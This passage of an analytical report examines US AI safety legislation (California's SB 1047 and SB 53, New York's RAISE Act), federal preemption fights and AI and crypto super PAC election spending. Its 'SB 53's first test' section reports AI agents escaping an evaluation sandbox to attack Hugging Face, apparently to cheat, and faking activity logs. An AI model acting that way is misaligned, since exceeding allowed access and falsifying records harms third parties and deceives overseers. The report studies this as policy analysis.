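Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer, but only for reports of illegal conduct, and a company can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law.

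Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before any state had enacted a law of this kind. Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, wrote the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She and the legislators then agreed that she would sign the bill as it stood and they would pass her changes the following year.

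Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The version she signed required yearly independent audits and a published summary of each, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On 27 March 2026 she signed her amendments, which brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

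New York is still stricter in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, amended in 2026 |
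|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing at least $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune, and suppliers of the computing power | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with further duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | A similar division between developers and large developers |
| Main duties | Adopt a safety protocol, be able to shut models down, and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days | The same frameworks and model reports, with incident reports within 72 hours |
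| Liability | For harm or an imminent threat to public safety | For breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework | For failing to report or making false statements, with no private right to sue |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | Every year in the text of December 2025, before the amendments aligned it with SB 53 |

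The most important provision missing from the signed laws is the vetoed bill's power to stop a dangerous release. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing an unreasonably risky model, regardless of what it had disclosed. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow a safety standard of its own choosing. A developer that violates its standard faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law classes as "large" and much less for the biggest.

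### Why the milder laws passed

The legislature had already passed Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, so the main question is why Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025. The 2024 fight may have helped by attracting allies. Two of the three original sponsors returned, and unions and the state Democratic Party joined them. After the veto, some supporters had warned the industry that it would next face a broader coalition with harsher demands. SB 53 did look moderate next to SB 1047, and the Assembly committee's analysis introduced it as "much narrower than its predecessor". But fear of a harsher law should have led companies to offer concessions, and instead Wiener kept making them.

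The expert report better explains Newsom's signature. He had asked for rules based on evidence, and his own advisers had now supplied recommendations, so he could sign without admitting the veto was a mistake. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report may have given Wiener "the green light" too. The report's influence resembles the expert influence over unsure officials that Haas described, but it also depended on the earlier fight, because Newsom convened the experts as part of his response to SB 1047.

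The experts' support did not stop legislators from weakening their recommendations after companies objected. The report recommended ways to adapt the thresholds over time, but legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust them. It also suggested broader whistleblower protections, but legislators excluded contractors.

The light burden on companies best explains what remained in the final text. Each of the listed changes reduced what companies had to do, how many companies had to do it, or what they risked by failing. SB 53's supporters told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. But OpenAI and the trade associations still opposed the bill, perhaps because they expected stricter laws to follow, so the light burden can't be the whole explanation.

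It is also unclear how expensive SB 1047 would have been. On the first trading day after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the market, even though the bill's chance of becoming law had been about one in three on prediction markets. Investors evidently did not think the veto had spared those four companies a very large cost. But a small cost would not be detectable in a single day's prices, and OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded.

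The advocates therefore got SB 53 passed despite organised opposition, without first winning a fight over frontier AI, and New York's legislature acted before California's law existed. Both facts are only weak evidence against the conditional version of the claim, because the advocates mostly got provisions their opponents could tolerate.

SB 53 was itself a contested win, so its effect on other states can show how much such a win achieves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, and SB 53 changed what that bill contained. Hochul could point to a law that California had accepted, and her amendments weakened New York's bill to bring it closer to SB 53. An early, modest win can therefore spread quickly and still make stronger laws harder to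 pass.

### SB 53's first test

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test that summer, when OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat. Around 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on their own, found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

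At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Two of its four categories, stolen or altered models and loss of control, count only if they cause death or injury. A third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised, meaning harm on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage.

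The fourth category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. LawAI, a legal research group, said it was "far from clear" whether a cybersecurity test counts. The version of SB 53 before the last amendments might have given the state a better argument for demanding a report, because fewer of its categories depended on actual harm.

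The state might not have learned much about the incident if OpenAI had kept quiet. The company disclosed it and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, investigate. The researchers agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Auditors with a legal mandate would have been in a stronger position to refuse such limits.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, he had an interest in saying so, but the bill's wider liability for threats to public safety makes his view reasonable. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack, since an auditor can find that a company is following its safety plan and still miss a flaw in the plan. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had signed the 2024 letter, said they did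 not regret opposing the bill, though Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies are complying. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the state's first summary of them is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

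California Attorney General Rob Bonta began enforcement in August by opening an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. On 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office is also hiring AI specialists, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

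The incident changed the stance of some who had resisted stricter rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, though a company under investigation has reason to look cooperative. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that Newsom signed two bills in September setting standards for outside audits and independent assessments of AI systems. Eight days after that report, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047. The advocates' defeated bill had left officials with detailed proposals to return to once an accident made the risk hard to dismiss, even though the advocates had not beaten Newsom or OpenAI in the meantime.

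## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law in the second half of 2025, months after Congress nearly stopped states from regulating AI. A budget bill had included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. This is the best candidate for a contested win by AI safety advocates, because large technology companies, a senior senator and members of the Trump administration all wanted the moratorium. But most of its opponents were motivated by concerns other than AI safety, and keeping them as allies may have made it harder for AI safety groups to bargain with Congress later.

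### The moratorium in the budget bill

Senator Ted Cruz, who leads the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea of a federal ban on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, according to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station. The House passed a version that would have barred states from regulating AI and automated decision-making for a decade, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025).

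Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so they could pass the moratorium without any Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that Cruz's committee got around this in June by rewriting the moratorium as a condition for receiving money from a federal broadband programme. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted the change.

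The rewrite also gave opponents a new argument. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), they warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of the programme's entire $42 billion, not just of $500 million in new money.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican opponent. She first agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including a Tennessee law that stops AI tools from copying artists' voices without consent. Advocacy groups said a loophole in the text would still strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists. Blackburn backed out and joined Democrats in moving to delete the provision. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

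The fight was closer than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats and every Democrat opposed the moratorium, so the outcome depended on whether at least four Republicans would join them.

### Who persuaded the Republicans

Much of the pressure on those senators came from their own party. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led most Republican governors in a letter against the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported before the vote that the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank,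 had also objected.

The activist Mike Davis went on the conservative podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and told viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* adds that Davis texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, while the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed for the moratorium.

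On the left, Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy, organised more than 140 civil society groups. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to lawmakers.

AI safety groups played a real but smaller part. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group run by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, helped coordinate an appeal from over 60,000 people. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) lists ARI's partners, which were mainly child-safety and consumer groups. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, writes that the protest group PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside the push Bannon led. He thinks senators gave way because they believed the opposition was genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if AI safety funders had visibly built it.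 If he is right, AI safety groups benefited from broad public support that they had not organised.

A senator could therefore learn little from the vote about how strong AI safety groups were. Suppose the senator thinks there is a 20% chance that they are strong. If the moratorium had a 90% chance of failing against strong groups and an 80% chance against weak ones, its failure should raise the senator's estimate only to about 22% (0.18 / 0.82). These numbers are invented, but any pair this close together gives a similar result. The vote was much better evidence of what Republican governors could do.

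The opponents were also defending the status quo, which Baumgartner and colleagues found to be the easier side of a lobbying fight. Still, their win had practical effects that did not depend on anyone fearing AI safety groups. It left California free to enact SB 53 three months later, and a federal bill soon included parts of that law.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption, in which federal rules override state laws on the same subject, tried again within five months. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found Republicans openly split over the idea. Leicht writes in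 *The Night Before Preemption* that the opposing coalition ranged from Bannon to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

In early December, Scalise gave up his attempt to pass the ban. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the industry would have to "concede far more ground" next time, because AI was becoming less popular and Trump had lost credibility by backing a losing effort.

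Trump then issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, and those on frontier AI survived. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that same month, and California's attorney general was enforcing SB 53 by the following August.

The administration still needed Congress to override state AI laws. Its March 2026 framework, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, called for a law preempting those that imposed "undue burdens". States could keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, but could not regulate how companies develop AI. The exception for general laws was a concession to the groups that had done most to defeat the moratorium, but it did not cover laws like SB 53, which regulate development.

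Blackburn did not share AI safety groups' attachment to those laws either. She wrote her own federal bill, which would make developers manage catastrophic risks and, according to her office's summary, preempt state laws on the same subject. She had fought a ban that offered nothing in return, but was willing to override state safety laws if federal ones replaced them.

### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

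In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had called the moratorium "morally bankrupt", agreed to join him and wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to act. They published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June.

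Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Licensed outside auditors would check them twice a year. Fines for breaking the safety rules could reach $1 million a day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year to run the system. In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

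The 2025 moratorium contained nothing for developers' critics, so this was a large change. The two earlier defeats probably contributed to it, because they showed Obernolte that he could not get preemption without Democrats. Wins can therefore create influence even when no legislator fears losing their seat, since people who have blocked a proposal twice can expect its sponsors to offer them something the third time. Mythos is the obvious rival explanation, and Trahan's own account supports it.

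The draft mainly favored people worried about catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that it had strong provisions on frontier AI and none on child safety. Child-safety groups had done more to stop the moratorium, but they would have gained nothing from the deal their victory helped bring about.

### The advertisements against Trahan

ARI began advertising against Trahan in her district on 1 June, three days before the draft appeared. It had already launched a voter petition with Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, and groups including Public Citizen and Demand Progress. The petition had gathered over 4,000 signatures, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

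One advertisement showed civil rights marches of the 1960s and said that "AI oligarchs" wanted to reverse the movement's gains and that Trahan was "taking their side". Another played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, a suicide and a school shooting. Keller, in *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*, puts the cost at six figures and calls the campaign character assassination. He notes that Carson was much more careful in a Boston Globe article, accepting that the draft would preserve many existing state rules on AI. Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election, so the advertisements were very unlikely to unseat her. Keller thought they might alienate an ally or serve as a warning to others.

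The draft bill drew broad opposition. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to drop the preemption clause. Demand Progress and over 130 other groups, including a large service workers' union, asked congressional leaders to reject the bill. The chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

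### Whether the coalition could still trade

Leicht had wanted a deal of this kind since 2025. He argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that safety advocates and the industry both overestimated their chances in a long fight, because rising public attention would push each to the margins of its own coalition. After the advertisements, he blamed the alliance that had defeated the moratorium, since ARI could not accept preemption in exchange for safety rules without losing its child-safety, union and populist allies. He also worried that politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the coalition on privacy, copyright or jobs had now seen what might happen to a member of Congress who tried to compromise.

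The coalition had a reason to refuse an early deal regardless of its allies. As Leicht himself describes its thinking, state laws and growing public concern would keep improving the terms, so it made sense to defeat such a deal quickly. The coming election was another reason to wait. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that a Democratic House would start from the party's own framework and concede less to the industry.

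The draft also had faults that would have troubled an AI safety group with no allies to consider. Bullock called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Courts would probably ask whether a state law had the effect of regulating AI development, however it was labeled. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that reading, the draft would override Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state laws on chatbots and children. Worse, in Bullock's view, it would block stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029, when the risks would be greater.

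Bullock expected most of the AI safety community, and other opponents such as child-safety advocates, to support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. That counts against Leicht's view that the alliance was the main obstacle, though it is only a prediction.

The next version, the FRONTIER Act, was a partial test. Trahan and Obernolte introduced it on 21 July. It narrowed the preemption and let the commerce secretary restrict a developer's activities in an emergency. Encode's general counsel called it "meaningfully better" in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, and Leicht thought it "actually worth going for". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the changes but withheld its support, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lapse at once while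 the federal audit system took years to build. The new version also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, which made the terms worse on that point.

These responses suggest that safety groups could still negotiate over details. No group had to choose between a final deal and its own allies, because Congress never brought such a deal to a vote.

### The bills of December 2026

By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, after the midterms.

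On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two new proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

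| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Almost all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year | Sponsors revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mainly laws on catastrophic risk, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency powers | Trahan revised it |
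| Three bills, December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Congress has passed none |

Waiting quickly brought better terms, at least on paper. It is less clear how much credit the coalition deserves. Trahan's office attributes the July changes to seven weeks of feedback, which presumably included complaints from ARI and its allies. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the same summer, and the November elections then gave Democrats less need to compromise. The coalition caused neither event, though it was not merely lucky, because it had bet that public concern would grow.

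Fewer Republicans support the better terms. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three bills, and a committee funded by Public First spent nearly $880,000 on advertisements for her in a June primary, according to Deseret News (2026). A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a veto override. If Republicans ask for preemption again in exchange for their votes, ARI will face the choice that Leicht described, with the same allies.

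His fear that the advertisements would scare politicians away seems less justified. Trahan, their target, twice returned with proposals closer to what ARI wanted, and other members of Congress have since written stricter ones. The advertisements may have deterred Republicans who were considering a compromise, but that effect would be hard to separate from their other reasons for staying away.

The refusal in June probably did not stop a law from passing, since Leicht himself thought the draft would never pass, but it may have delayed one. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, and until Congress acts, the White House is improvising the rules. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. In the week the new bills appeared, its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a demand that a later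 president could drop as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order.

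## Election spending on cryptocurrency and AI, 2024–2026

While Congress was rewriting its AI bills in 2026, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs were spending about $250 million to influence that year's congressional elections. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, had helped unseat the senator who chaired the banking committee. AI investors then copied Fairshake, and supporters of AI safety built a network to oppose them. If defeating some politicians makes others more obliging, there should be evidence of it in these campaigns.

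### Fairshake and the GENIUS Act

Fairshake's donors include the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It spends heavily against candidates who want strict rules for the industry and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, lists three candidates Fairshake spent against in 2024, all of whom lost: Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio ($40 million), California Senate candidate Katie Porter ($10 million), and Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York ($2 million).

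It is hard to tell how much the money affected any of those races. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024 and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate. Porter ran against a better-known Democrat, Adam Schiff. Bowman also faced more than $14 million of spending by a pro-Israel super PAC.

Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat anyway. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Members of Congress could not measure how much Fairshake had contributed to the result. Ohio politicians had faced the same uncertainty after Governor Herrick's defeat in 1905.

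In June 2025 the Senate passed the GENIUS Act 68 to 30, and Trump signed it in July. It was the first federal law on stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry wanted the law because it made stablecoins a recognised, regulated product. Eighteen Democrats voted for it, and its supporters needed some of those votes to overcome a filibuster.

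The order of events fits the claim that wins create influence, and Fairshake's reputation probably moved some votes. But Republicans had also won the presidency and the Senate in 2024, and Trump supported the bill. Two of the eighteen Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, had won their seats with about $10 million each from Fairshake. So some of its influence came from electing allies, as the Townsend Plan had done in the 1930s, rather than from legislators' fear of it.

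Fairshake's reputation also had limits. *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats voted down the crypto industry's top priority in September 2026 despite threats from Fairshake. The vote came less than two years after a $40 million victory and before the midterms, when Fairshake's record still looked excellent.

### Brown's return

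Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe after suffering bruising Senate* (2026) reported that days after that vote, Fairshake said it would spend $30 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown was not in the Senate when it voted on the bill, but he would likely have a large say in regulating the industry if he won. The industry eventually spent $64 million on the race, the most it had ever spent on one contest.

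Brown made the spending against him a campaign issue. He warned supporters in Toledo that new data centres would raise their electricity rates, and said the "crypto/data center crowd" was attacking him because he would take them on. On 3 November he beat the Republican Jon Husted by 50% to 45%, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

The industry spent about 60% more than Fairshake had in 2024, against the same candidate in the same state, and got the opposite result. The most obvious difference was the national mood: Trump carried Ohio easily in 2024, whereas Democrats gained seven Senate seats in 2026. Fairshake probably contributed less to the 2024 result than it claimed. The 2026 result is not strong evidence that its money was useless, since Husted ran in a very bad year for Republicans. However, politicians who had taken the 2024 result at face value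 now had good reason to be less afraid of the industry's spending.

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) separated the safe races from the close ones in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 0 |
| Competitive | 10 | 8 |

The two rows add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly below Fairshake's own count. In her tracker's *Election results*, White counts a general election as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. A group with no effect on voters could expect to win about half of such races, so 10 out of 18 is weak evidence of power. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing losing candidates.

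Fairshake did worst in the general election, where it lost three of its four competitive races. One of the losers was Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. His defeat showed that Fairshake could not reliably protect the legislators who had helped it. Cryptocurrency super PACs did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent backed winners. Fewer people vote in primaries, and voters can't choose by party.

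### The AI networks

Leading the Future set out to do for AI what Fairshake had done for cryptocurrency. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. At its launch, it said it would oppose candidates who did not share its "pro-AI agenda".

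Public First launched some months later to counter it, also with one arm for each party. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-leads the group. Anthropic's $40 million gift cannot pay for election campaigns, so the campaign money had to come from others, such as the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

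There were other AI groups too. Totals for the election differ widely, mostly because they cover different groups and periods. For example, Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) counts only direct spending by groups that favour the industry.

| Total | Who spent it | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | All cryptocurrency and AI super PACs | Whole election cycle | White |
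| $170 million | All cryptocurrency super PACs | Whole election cycle | White |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | Whole election cycle | Sataua |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries only | Sledge |
| $29 million | Groups that favour the AI industry | Up to late October | Rouhandeh |

Cryptocurrency's $170 million and AI's $79 million add up to almost exactly White's $250 million. The $28 million difference between AI's $79 million and the $50.7 million must include the two networks' general-election spending and all spending by other AI groups.

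### New York's 12th District

Nearly half of the two networks' primary money went to one race, the June 2026 Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The primary would in practice choose his successor. One candidate was Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future promised in November 2025 to stop him and spent about $8.1 million opposing him.

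Estimates of the spending for Bores range from $12 million to $19 million. Sledge found in federal filings that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Sataua puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, published the week of the primary, puts that share at roughly $12 million, and the total at more than $18 million when other super PACs that wanted strict AI rules are included. Leicht's figure of $19 million is close to that wider total. The remaining differences probably come from when each writer counted and which committees they treated as part of Public First.

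Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total on the primary. At least $12 million of that must have come from groups on neither side of the AI fight, which makes the effect of the AI spending even harder to determine.

Bores came a close second among five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, largely agreed with him on AI, the issue that had drawn the money. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* notes that he supported a moratorium on building data centres.

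### What each side made of it

Supporters of AI rules treated the defeat as a kind of success. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against the group brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Carson called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory because it showed how much money AI safety could raise. He also claimed that pressure from Public First had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment.

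Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as spin. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. He was right that Public First had spent more than its opponent and lost. But Leading the Future did not celebrate either, and its election-night statement left out Bores's name and praised "strong and smart guardrails". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought it was reasonable to argue that the group should have supported Bores, because Lasher's moratorium could do the industry more harm.

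Bores rose while the attack was drawing a backlash and his supporters were spending $18 million, and nobody has separated the two effects. This weakens Calvin's account. If the money lifted Bores, the attack may not have backfired at all, and could even have cost him the seat. Crediting the backlash instead would mean that the money mattered less than his supporters claim.

Leicht concludes that no one has a compelling story about the result, and this is the most convincing reading. He describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start, so, by the reasoning in the earlier example, politicians could learn little from the result about either network's strength. The result also could not show what voters thought of AI safety, because they would have elected a supporter of the RAISE Act either way.

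A person who knew Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack anyone else as heavily as it had attacked Bores. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, although it still had $34 million. If the group had believed that its attack on Bores frightened Congress, it would probably have tried to do the same again.

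Public First's spending may have contributed to this retreat by showing that any large attack would meet a larger response. If so, Public First changed an opponent's behaviour by fighting hard and losing, which supports the view that effort can send a signal even when it doesn't bring victory. But the public was also turning against the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centre construction. Leading the Future might have become cautious even if Public First had stayed out.

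### The November results

Neither network spent much on close races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. As with Fairshake, the networks' wins in safe seats are little evidence of their strength. The table below lists seven competitive districts and states where at least one network had spent money, in the primary or the general election.

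| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican), with an allied group | None reported | Andrews (Democrat) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | None reported | Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican) | None reported | Davis (Democrat) |
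| Alabama 2nd | None reported | $960,000 for Marques (Republican) | Figures (Democrat) |
| Colorado 8th | None reported | $600,000 against Evans (Republican) | Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of four. The networks opposed each other only in Florida, where Leading the Future backed the winner and spent less than a third as much as Public First.

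Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That description is incomplete, because most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. A third organisation, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

Guessing that the Democrat would win gives the right result in six of the seven races in the table. The exception is Nebraska, where the Republican incumbent faced an independent and no Democrat appears in the results. Knowing which AI network supported a candidate would have been much less useful for predicting the winner.

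Rich donors with no particular interest in AI also lost that night. Gioino (2026) notes in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk's pick lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. So it would be a mistake to attribute the AI networks' losses mainly to voters' opinions of them.

### Data centres on the ballot

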